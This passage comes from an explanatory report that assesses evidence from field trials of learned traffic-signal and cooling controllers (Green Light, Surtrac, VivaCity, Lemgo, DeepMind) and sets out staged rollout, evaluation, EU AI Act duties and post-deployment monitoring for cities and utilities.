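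Average delay at the main junctions fell by 15% to 30%. Stops on main roads fell by 25.2% after the system introduced green waves. The article also reports that drivers making a round trip through 58 signals on Chaoyang Road outside peak hours now stop seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19. That fall of about 60% is more than twice the monitored figure for main roads, so the size of the reduction depends on the road and hour chosen.

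The published results leave out pedestrians and drivers on side streets, who can lose time when a green wave favours the main road, as they did in the Melbourne simulations. The comparison may also be skewed, because the system's first months included part of the school summer holidays, when traffic is lighter, and the article gives no dates for the baseline.

### Green Light and Surtrac

Google's Green Light, probably the most widely publicised AI traffic-signal project, recommends changes to existing signal timing plans but doesn't control the signals. It models junctions using driving data from Google Maps, and city engineers decide whether to adopt its recommendations. Google's *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI* describes this process without mentioning reinforcement learning.

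The headline result is a potential reduction of up to 30% in stops and up to 10% in emissions. According to a footnote, the figure for stops comes from Google's own before-and-after analysis of early tests in 2022 and 2023, averaged over coordinated junctions. The emissions figure comes from a US Department of Energy emissions model that treats all traffic as one type of fuel-burning vehicle. In the same footnote, Google warns that the numbers vary between sites and will probably change.

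Google published those figures when the project had reached 70 junctions in 12 cities. It was still quoting the same "early numbers" when the project covered 18 cities, including 114 junctions in Boston. City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports more than 100 retimed or coordinated junctions in 20 neighbourhoods, but that count doesn't show how well the program works.

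Engineers in Greater Manchester obtained an average improvement of 9% where they made the recommended changes, according to Marketing Stockport's *TfGM partners with Google on AI project to reduce emissions*. This average is consistent with a maximum of 30%, but it is the better guide to what the next city can expect.

Green Light would be unusually easy to test properly. Google says engineers can implement a recommendation in as little as five minutes, and going back to the old plan should be about as quick. A city could switch between the two plans from day to day, and Google already has the driving data to compare them. Vancouver has time to do this because its pilot runs from 17 July 2026 to the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

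Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, controls signals directly, but it plans instead of learning. Each junction groups approaching vehicles into clusters and treats each cluster as a job to be scheduled on a single machine (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013, *SURTRAC*). The junction searches for the order of jobs with the least total delay, looking 120 seconds ahead and revising the schedule as often as once a second. It then sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the vehicles heading their way.

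Suppose two cars are waiting on a side street. They can get a green light immediately and need it for 4 seconds. Ten cars on the main road will reach the junction in 5 seconds and need 20 seconds to pass. Changing the lights takes 3 seconds.

side street first: 10 cars × 2 seconds = 20 vehicle-seconds of delay

main road first: 2 cars × 28 seconds = 56 vehicle-seconds of delay

The scheduler would therefore serve the side street first.

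The developers tested Surtrac at nine junctions in the East Liberty area. It replaced coordinated plans optimised for the morning and evening rush and actuated control at other times, which together made a respectable baseline. Test vehicles drove through the network before and after the change in four periods of the day. Surtrac did 20% to 40% better overall on travel time, speed, stops, waiting, fuel and emissions. These metrics all come from the same drives, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate measurements would be. The US Department of Transportation's *Real-Time Adaptive Traffic Signal Control for Urban Road Networks* (2013) summarises this pilot and is not a second evaluation.

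Surtrac's gains are as large as most of those reported for learned signal controllers, so a city that wants to improve on its old signal plans should also consider a planner like Surtrac.

### Reinforcement learning at junctions in Manchester and Cambridge

VivaCity's Smart Junctions, the controller behind the Salford trials described earlier, uses reinforcement learning. The company's best-known result is a 23% cut in journey time at one junction. The average fell from 55 seconds over 103,525 journeys under the existing controller to 43 seconds over 57,660 journeys under the learned one (VivaCity, 2022).

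Those rounded averages give a cut of 22%, but the cut from the unrounded ones could be about 20% to 23%. VivaCity doesn't report the number of days, which would be a better guide to the uncertainty than the number of journeys.

The company's largest figure, 45% less waiting, comes from a simulation of six junctions reported by Highways News. The company's field results range from 30% shorter journeys to no gain over the recalibrated MOVA system in Cambridge. The sites and metrics differ, but a buyer who saw only the simulation result would expect far too much.

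Connection data in the Salford report cast doubt on its smallest gains. When a sensor loses its connection, the software fills in a fail-safe value, and the controller effectively cannot detect vehicles or pedestrians there. UKTIN reports that the crossing had an acceptable 5G connection for only 60.8% of the week, compared with 95% and 97% on 4G at the other two junctions. Yet the controller improved on SCOOT at the crossing by 6% on 5G and 5% on 4G. The outages may have occurred mostly when the controller was not in control. Otherwise, either live data matter little at such a simple site or chance explains much of both results.

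The project estimated that each 1% cut in journey time at a single junction would save road users £45,000 a year, so overestimating the cut by five percentage points would overstate the benefit by £225,000 a year.

The Cambridge pilot had a better plan. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation* (2021) set out a 12-month trial at one independent junction under MOVA and in a busy area under SCOOT, with separate measures for pedestrian waits, cyclist waits, bus journey times and general traffic. An outside evaluator then compared the learned controller with MOVA, a comparison VivaCity had earlier said it would try to arrange.

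The published findings cover less than the plan called for. Connecting Cambridgeshire reports "significant benefits for active travel" but gives no waiting times to support this. The key findings VivaCity lists from the external evaluation are about its sensors, which were as accurate as the wire loops buried in the road. A city could connect those sensors to a conventional controller, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the learned controller helps.

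VivaCity now describes Smart Junctions as the predecessor of Smart Signal Control, a product it is offering to councils through an early adopter programme. Greater Manchester has since worked with VivaCity and the simulation company Aimsun on 12 more junctions in Hindley and Chorlton. ITS UK's *Greater Manchester 5G Smart Decarbonisation Network* reports better signal timing and less idling there, but gives no figures and does not mention reinforcement learning.

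### Nine comparisons in Lemgo

The other documented trial took place in Lemgo, a town in north-west Germany. The research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA fitted one junction with cameras and radar and trained a policy in simulation. Müller (2024), in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, gives its reward:

reward = −(α₁ × vehicle travel time + α₂ × pedestrian travel time)

The weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance between drivers and pedestrians. The team also masked some actions that would have shortened travel times but that drivers would dislike, because this dislike was hard to express in the reward. A separate safety layer enforced the traffic rules.

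The team compared the policy with the conventional controller nine times, for one to several hours each, during periods with very similar traffic volumes. Travel time fell by about 10% on average. The cameras could not detect queues beyond their range, so the team also checked Google's vehicle data for 300 metres in each direction and again found a reduction. This second check strengthens the result because a controller could otherwise appear to perform well by moving its queue out of the cameras' range.

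Chance can still strongly affect the average of nine short comparisons. If the difference between matched periods has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% margin on the average is about ±8 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 10% gain from no gain. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin is about ±12 points, and a 10% gain could be due to chance. The developers also chose the periods themselves. Matching on volume is sensible, but publishing the selection rule in advance would have made the result more convincing.

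Only the travel times were measured on the street. The 15% to 20% cuts in noise and pollutants and the cut of up to 20% in stops came from simulation, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022). The institute had planned to control a street with ten sets of signals, but upgrading the hardware took so much work that it finished only one set in the 30-month project.

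### Had anyone deployed such a controller by 2024?

VivaCity's signal controller, which is based on reinforcement learning, went live in early 2020 and was running three neighbouring junctions in Salford by that September, according to Traffic Technology Today (2020). The Lemgo trial had also finished by 2022. *GuideLight* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) was therefore wrong, taken literally, to state that no such controller had yet reached the real world. The Salford dates also cast doubt on the claim that Lemgo was first, although Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* refers specifically to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

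The practical obstacles listed in *GuideLight* are more persuasive. Learned controllers usually need to know queues or vehicle positions, but most cities can reliably measure only traffic flow. These controllers also usually pick any phase at any time, which most signal hardware can't do because it supports only a fixed order of phases. Engineers expect the signal cycle to lengthen steadily as traffic grows, but under learned policies it often doesn't.

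The field trials fit this account. The Salford and Lemgo trials both needed new sensors and extra control hardware, and after the Cambridge trial VivaCity added an option for a fixed stage order. *GuideLight* proposes a policy that uses only flow data and changes each phase by 5 seconds or not at all, but its evidence comes from simulation. In March 2026, Kwesiga and colleagues still listed simplified signal timings and untested robustness among the reasons that learned signals were not ready for the field. Trials so far have been small, and a published evaluation of a learned policy controlling a large signal network would be new.

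### Google's data centres

The best-known energy claims come from Google. In July 2016 its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40%. It also reported a 15% cut in total overhead, which is all the energy the site uses beyond its computers. If that overhead was equal to 12% of the computers' energy use before the cut, the same result would be a saving of 1.8 units out of every 112, or about 1.6% of the site's electricity.

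The 2016 system recommended settings to human operators. DeepMind illustrated its effect with one typical day of testing, during which engineers turned the recommendations on and later off. Turning the recommendations on and off is a good way to test their effect, but one day is a very small sample.

In August 2018 DeepMind announced that its software was controlling cooling directly. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. DeepMind attributed the increase in savings to the software learning from more data. But those months included a winter, and one of Google's operators praised the software for exploiting the cold weather. A comparison with the historical level cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of the season, and DeepMind published no confidence interval or plant data with its figures.

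People disagree about whether this was reinforcement learning. The 2016 networks learned from records to predict efficiency, which is ordinary supervised learning. The 2018 software predicted the result of each possible action and chose the one predicted to use the least energy within safety limits. If reinforcement learning means only methods that learn long-term value through trial and error, the 2018 software was predictive control with a learned model. A broader definition includes any system that improves its decisions using data from its own actions.

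Google's researchers have used both labels. A 2018 paper by Nevena Lazic and colleagues, on controlling the air on a data-centre server floor, has "model-predictive control" in its title and "reinforcement learning" in its abstract. Luo and colleagues describe their Trane trials as reinforcement learning that builds on the data-centre work. The broader definition seems reasonable, and whether the software keeps learning and experimenting after installation matters more to a plant owner than the label. The label is more important to anyone who cites the 40% as proof that reinforcement learning works in the field, because the 2016 system has the weakest case for being called reinforcement learning.

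### Newer energy systems

Zhan and colleagues trained a policy on a Chinese data centre's records and reported cooling savings of 14% to 21% over more than 2,000 hours (about 83 days) of live experiments, which is fairly long for this field. Meta said in 2024 that a policy trained in a simulator had cut the energy used by supply fans by 20%, and water use by 4%, in one pilot region. Fans are only part of a cooling system, so the 20% is not comparable with the Chinese result.

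For buildings, the daily alternation in the Trane trials still makes them better evidence than any of these announcements.

Power grid operators have much less to report. The clearest example is a software prototype in the control centre of State Grid's company in Jiangsu, China, which Ruisheng Diao and colleagues described in 2020. Its learned policy received data from the grid's management system every five minutes and proposed actions to regulate voltage and reduce losses. The published tests scored it on snapshots of the real grid. This is useful evidence that the software can handle live data, but the work resembles shadow operation more than a field trial. Grid operators have good reason to adopt learned controllers slowly, because a bad action can cut off thousands of customers.

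### Water: prediction first

Well-documented full-scale trials of learned control are hard to find in water treatment, aeration, pumping or drainage. Some of the work that looks closest to field use is about prediction rather than control.

*GVFs in the Real World* (2023), for example, uses reinforcement-learning algorithms to predict sensor readings at a drinking-water plant. A general value function, or GVF, estimates a sum of future readings, discounted as future rewards are in training. Multiplying the sum by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, turns it into a weighted average of future readings. With one reading a second and γ at 0.99, about 63% of the weight falls on the next 100 seconds. An operator could use such a forecast to notice that a filter is clogging, but the forecast doesn't choose a setting. Good predictions are a step towards control but are not enough, as the cooling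 model that ignored its own settings shows.

*Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) trained a policy in simulation and then used it to control the liquid level in real connected tanks in a laboratory. The researchers stress that they do not recommend reinforcement learning for this task, which standard feedback control handles well. They wanted learned control to at least match standard control here before they turned to a harder problem, controlling acidity in wastewater treatment.

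*Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) comes closer to a working plant, because it trains the policy on an emulator built from the station's records. The emulator's two models together predict outflow from pumping power, and then the change in the tank's level. The researchers plan to move the policy to the physical station after training.

Small errors in an emulator like this can accumulate quickly. If the model overestimates an outflow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour by 5%, the tank gains 50 cubic metres an hour more than predicted. In a tank with a floor area of 100 square metres, the level would be a metre higher than predicted after two hours. In service, the controller would detect the rising level and could respond, but a policy trained to keep the tank nearly full might have too little time. A utility would therefore want a live trial, with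 the old level switches kept as a safeguard, before relying on any saving the emulator predicts.

### The cases compared

The table includes the Interstate 24 speed limits and the Trane plants for comparison. Its last column covers only what accompanied the headline result.

| Case | Reinforcement learning? | Design and comparator | Duration | Who measured | Disclosed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
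| Haidian signals, 13 junctions | Not stated | Change after switch-on, apparently from fixed-time plans | Not given | Not named | None |
| Chaoyang signals, 62 junctions | Not stated | Change after switch-on, baseline not given | Under three months | Not named | None |
| Green Light | Not described as such; recommends timings | Before and after, existing plans | Tests in 2022 and 2023 | Google | Warning that early figures vary |
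| Surtrac, 9 junctions | No, schedule-based planning | Before and after, coordinated and actuated control | Drives in four periods of the day | Developers | Range across metrics |
| VivaCity, Salford, 2021 | Yes | Average journey times, incumbent controller | 161,185 journeys, days not given | VivaCity | None |
| VivaCity, Salford, 2022 | Yes | Matching weekdays, SCOOT | Three days at two junctions, two days at a crossing | VivaCity | Call for more days of data |
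| VivaCity, Cambridge | Yes | Comparison with recalibrated MOVA | 12 months planned | Outside evaluator | None in the public summary |
| Lemgo, 1 junction | Yes | Nine matched periods, conventional control | One to several hours each | Developers | None |
| Interstate 24 speed limits | Yes, from March 2024 | Warnings: live policy against rules in shadow. Crashes: before and after | 15 mornings for warnings, two years for crashes | Developers; separate state evaluation of crashes | Crash results called preliminary |
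| Google data centres, 2018 | Disputed | Historical baseline | Nine months | Google and DeepMind | None |
| Chinese data centre | Yes | Live experiments, conventional control | Over 2,000 hours | Developers | Range of savings |
| Trane cooling plants | Yes | Daily alternation, tuned rules | About three months each | Developers | No intervals |
| Jiangsu grid prototype | Yes | Tests on snapshots of the live grid | Not comparable | Developers | Not a field saving |

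## Deciding on city-wide rollout

Most of these trials covered a few junctions, a few plants or one road. A city that wants a learned policy at 200 junctions has to decide how much it can infer from such results. It should set the conditions for expanding before anyone has seen the results of its own trial, while supporters and sceptics can still agree on those conditions.

### Conditions for each stage

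Suppose a city has tried a signal policy at ten junctions. Its plan for the rest might look like this, with numbers that each city would choose for itself:

| Stage | Junctions | Minimum length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 months | Delay per traveller down by at least 3%, no group limit breached |
| 2 | 40, drawn at random | 6 months, including winter | The same, with ordinary sensors and staffing |
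| 3 | 100 | 6 months | The same, and no worse delay on nearby roads |
| 4 | 200 | Permanent | Comparison days still show a gain |

The minimum gain should cover the cost of licences, sensors and maintenance. A policy that cuts delay by 1% may not be worth buying, even if the improvement is real.

Limits on harm should be judged more strictly than the gain. Suppose pedestrian waits may rise by at most 10%, and the trial finds a rise of 4% with a 95% interval from −3% to 11%. The estimate is within the limit, but the true rise could still exceed it. The plan should specify whether the estimate or the whole interval must stay below the limit. For very small groups, such as wheelchair users at one crossing, a fixed rule like a minimum crossing time that no policy can shorten works better than a limit on an average.

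Stopping rules also have to allow for repeated checks. If a policy has no effect and the city tests for a gain at the usual 5% level after each fifth of the data, the chance of at least one false success is about 14%. Requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at every check lowers that chance to 5%. The city can use a looser threshold for harm, because a false alarm only means running the old controller for a few days.

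The operator on duty should be able to switch the policy off at any time without asking the supplier. Switching it back on should require a named engineer and a written explanation. Evaluators must still include the days when an operator switched the policy off in the policy's results. Suppose a policy saves 5% on 95 days and uses 40% more energy on the other five, before an operator steps in. Leaving out the five bad days gives a saving of 5%, but the average over all 100 days is 2.75%.

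### A 5% saving that might be nothing

Suppose a utility owns 40 similar cooling plants and spends $10 million a year on their electricity. A four-month trial of a policy at one plant gives an estimated saving of 5%, with a 95% interval from −1% to 11%. This result is not significant by a conventional test, but if all values of the saving were equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 95% chance that the policy saves some energy at that plant.

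The decision depends on what each error would cost. Each percentage point of energy use is worth $100,000 a year across the 40 plants. Suppose the equipment has five years left. If installation costs $0.5 million, rejecting a policy that would save 5% loses $2.0 million, while installing one that raises energy use by 1% and removing it after a year loses $0.6 million. If installation costs $2 million, the losses are $0.5 million and $2.1 million, so installing a bad policy becomes the more expensive mistake.

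The utility also has to allow for the other 39 plants being different. Suppose it marks the expected saving down to 4% and assumes that the pilot plant could differ from the average one by a standard deviation of 2 points. It then compares four choices:

- Refusing costs nothing and saves nothing.
- Extending the trial for a year quadruples the data from the pilot plant and halves the margin of error there. The utility then decides about all 40 plants.
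- Expanding in stages puts the policy in ten randomly chosen plants for a year. This measures the average saving with a standard error of 1 point, and the utility then decides about the other 30.
- Installing everywhere now starts all the savings at once, and the utility can go back to the old controls after a year.

The table gives the expected net benefit over five years, in millions of dollars, ignoring the cost of running the trials.

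| Choice | Installation costs $0.5m | Installation costs $2m | Installation costs $4m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extend the trial | 1.18 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Expand in stages | 1.35 | 0.31 | −0.46 |
| Install everywhere now | 1.59 | 0.09 | −1.91 |

When installation is cheap and easy to reverse, waiting for a significant result wastes money. If installation costs $2 million, a staged rollout is the best option because the utility risks only a quarter of that cost before it learns more. If it costs $4 million, the utility should reject the rollout, even though the policy probably works.

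Extending the trial is never the best option in this comparison because it delays the savings by a year and adds no data on the other 39 plants. If the utility knew the pilot plant was typical, and so kept the 5% estimate, extending would be slightly better than the other options at an installation cost of about $2.5 million.

These sums cover only money. A policy that breaches a safety limit should fail whatever it saves.

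### From the pilot sites to the rest of the city

Pilot sites are rarely typical. Engineers tend to choose junctions with good detectors, since the policy needs them, and the developers watch those junctions and fix faults within hours. The pilot may also contain mostly busy junctions, or run only from spring to autumn. Each of these can make the controller perform better in the pilot than it will across the city.

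The city can correct for the mix of sites if it knows which features affect the gain. It sorts junctions into types and reweights the pilot's results:

city-wide gain = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

In this formula, g is the percentage cut in delay measured at one type of junction, and w is that type's share of city-wide delay. Suppose the policy cut delay by 8% at busy junctions and 2% at quiet ones. If busy junctions account for 80% of the delay in the pilot, the pilot's overall gain is 6.8%. If they account for 30% of the delay across the city, the expected city-wide gain is 3.8%.

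This calculation fails when the city has a type of junction that the pilot left out. Suppose 20% of the city's delay is at junctions with unreliable detectors, and the 3.8% cut applies only to the rest. If the effect at those junctions could be anything from a 10% increase in delay to a 5% cut, the city-wide cut could be anywhere from 1.0% to 4.0%. The only way to narrow that range is to test the policy at some of those junctions. Reweighting also cannot account for a season the pilot didn't cover, or for what happens once neighbouring junctions all run the policy.

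The existing controllers also have to be comparable. A gain over old fixed-time plans doesn't carry over to districts that already use SCOOT. The Suzhou comparison found a difference of only about 4% between the learned controller and SCOOT.

Even an accurate average is a poor guide to a single new junction. Suppose ten pilot junctions have an average gain of 5%, with a standard deviation of 6 points between junctions. The 95% interval for the average runs from about 1% to 9%, but the interval for the next junction runs from about −9% to 19%. The city should therefore expect to put the old controller back at some junctions and should budget for identifying them.

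If engineers retrain the policy for each site, the pilot is evidence about their training procedure, not the network it produced, so each new network needs its own simulation and shadow tests. A city can also record the hours that specialists spend on each pilot junction and use them to estimate the staff time needed for 200 junctions. If the total is more than its specialists can provide, the next stage should run with the staffing the city will actually have.

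### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places its strictest infrastructure requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that acts as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property.

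A controller meant only for efficiency may still count as high-risk. The amended Article 6, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency, but the article's next paragraph still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore has to show both what the controller is for and what happens when it fails.

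The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples:

| Sector | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights accordingly | Traffic analysis that doesn't directly trigger changes |
| Water | Pressure sensing; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
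| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown | Forecasting demand to optimise the grid |

A learned signal controller closely matches the high-risk traffic example. A service like Green Light, which recommends timings for engineers to adopt, is probably not high-risk. A city might not avoid high-risk status by arguing that separate hardware prevents conflicting greens, so that a bad policy causes queues rather than collisions. In its draft, the European Commission tells assessors to consider such backups, but its example of adjusting traffic lights makes no exception for them, and another traffic example includes gridlock and blocked ambulances among the dangers. The draft is not binding and predates the July amendments, but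 a city would be prudent to plan for high-risk status until there is a final version.

The Commission interprets the category as applying only to operators that a member state has identified as critical entities under a separate EU directive on resilience. A small town's road authority might therefore fall outside it. District heating and district cooling are listed uses, but cooling an ordinary office building is not.

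According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a supplier can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in the contract if its marketing promotes those uses.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The July regulation moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for these infrastructure uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Act's general duty to help staff understand AI already applies.

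Separate rules apply to field tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market. Under Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, the developer must submit a plan covering the test's objectives, methods, places, duration and monitoring. The national market surveillance authority must approve the test, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. The developer must also register the test, which may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more.

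A year is long enough for a daily switching trial to detect a 5% effect, but too short for the four-stage plan above. The later stages would therefore have to count as ordinary use and meet all the duties that apply to it. The postponement covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk but not Article 60, so it is unclear how far Article 60 binds a trial that starts now.

Consent is another difficulty. SpringLex's *Article 61* (2024) requires informed consent from the subjects of a test before they take part. A city can ask the occupants of a house, but not every driver who approaches a junction. The Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, so it is debatable whether people who are only passing through count.

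Outside the EU, the main new guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and signals. CISA warns that models can drift away from the process they describe and that AI can bypass safety procedures. Both risks matter for learned controllers. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the advice as understanding the risks, choosing uses carefully, testing continuously and keeping human oversight. The advice is sensible but general. It doesn't set a minimum gain or require a particular trial design, so a US city that follows it would still have to choose its own.

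### Who measures the result

European law does not guarantee an independent evaluation either. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets suppliers of high-risk infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. Compliance also does not show that the controller performs better than the old one.

The city should therefore hire its own evaluator, whose fee does not depend on the finding. The evaluator needs the raw data, including records of faults and switch-offs, and the right to publish any result. An independent evaluator can't make up for a weak study design, but can reach a different result from the developers. On Interstate 24, the evaluation for the state found a much smaller fall in secondary crashes than the developers had.

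Publishing the trial plan in advance makes the evaluator's work easier to check. The plan should state the primary metric, the schedule, the analysis and the reasons for excluding data, and carry a date that nobody can alter. Evaluators will sometimes have good reasons to depart from the plan, such as a flooded road, and can then disclose the change and report the result with and without it.

Some suppliers offer contracts that pay them a share of measured savings, which moves part of the risk away from the city. But under a badly written contract, the city pays for random error in the measurements. Suppose a supplier receives half of each year's measured saving on a $10 million energy bill and owes nothing when the figure is negative. If the policy has no effect and the yearly estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the supplier still earns an average of about $60,000 a year.

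If the supplier is paid from measured savings, the contract should carry negative savings forward into later years, so that lucky and unlucky years cancel out. It should also set the baseline after the existing controller has been tuned, because the supplier gains from being compared with a badly tuned one. The contract also needs limits on discomfort, pedestrian waits and wear, because the supplier could otherwise be rewarded for savings that make these worse.

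### A record of objectives and changes

People who take over the system five years later will need to know what it was supposed to do. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, and what evidence would prove their assumptions wrong. The designers update it whenever the system or its use changes. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a one-off description of a model is not enough, because a deployed system changes its surroundings and then learns from the result.

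For a signal policy, one entry might read: "The reward is the negative of vehicle delay. We assume pedestrian waits will rise by no more than 10%. If they exceed that limit for two weeks, we will stop and change the reward." The next entry would record what happened to pedestrian waits, who changed the reward and which version followed. Writing the assumption down lets a later engineer check it.

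Gilbert and colleagues include an example from traffic control, but they don't test whether using their proposed format leads to better decisions. A supplier could also fill it in with vague statements. The format would be more useful if the city's evaluator signed each entry and the contract required an entry before every update.

### After rollout

A policy can perform worse over time without anyone changing it, because detectors fail, traffic moves to new housing estates, and chillers age. Once the whole city runs the policy, operators can't tell from total delay or energy use how much of a change the policy caused, because they have nothing left to compare it with.

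The city can keep measuring the new controller's savings by running the old one on randomly chosen days. If a cooling policy saves 5%, using the old controls on 10% of days gives up savings worth 0.5% of the energy bill. If daily energy use has a standard deviation of 10% and days are independent, a year of data measures one plant's saving to within about 3.4 percentage points either way. With days drawn separately for each of 40 plants, the margin for the average saving would be about 0.5 points if the plants' errors were independent, but wider in practice because the plants share the same weather.

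Where heat or water carries over from one day to the next, the utility should reserve runs of several days for the old controller and discard the first day's data from each run. It should list any exceptions, such as a heatwave, before it draws the dates. The reserved days also give operators regular practice in switching back to the old controller. The utility can't detect slow effects such as induced traffic this way, so it still needs comparison towns to measure them.

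The old controller has to stay well tuned, or the comparison will unfairly favour the learned policy. A learned policy could seem to improve every year compared with a fixed-time plan that nobody updates, even if its performance stayed the same. Engineers should retune the old plans every few years and record the dates.

Retraining produces a new version of the controller, even if the code and the reward stay the same. The new version should go through shadow operation and the kind of release tests used in Tennessee, and then run on a small share of days before it replaces the current one. Evaluators should compare it with the version the city first approved as well as the latest one. If the rules allow each monthly update to lengthen pedestrian waits by up to 1%, twelve updates can lengthen them by almost 13%.

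The EU's rules will similarly require a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the European Commission's *Recital 128* exempts changes that result from continued learning if the supplier defined and assessed them in advance. A controller that retrains every night could qualify if its documents set out how far it may change. Suppliers will also need a plan for monitoring high-risk systems in use, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. A city that installs a controller before then can write its own plan that includes the reserved days and the conditions for switching the controller off.
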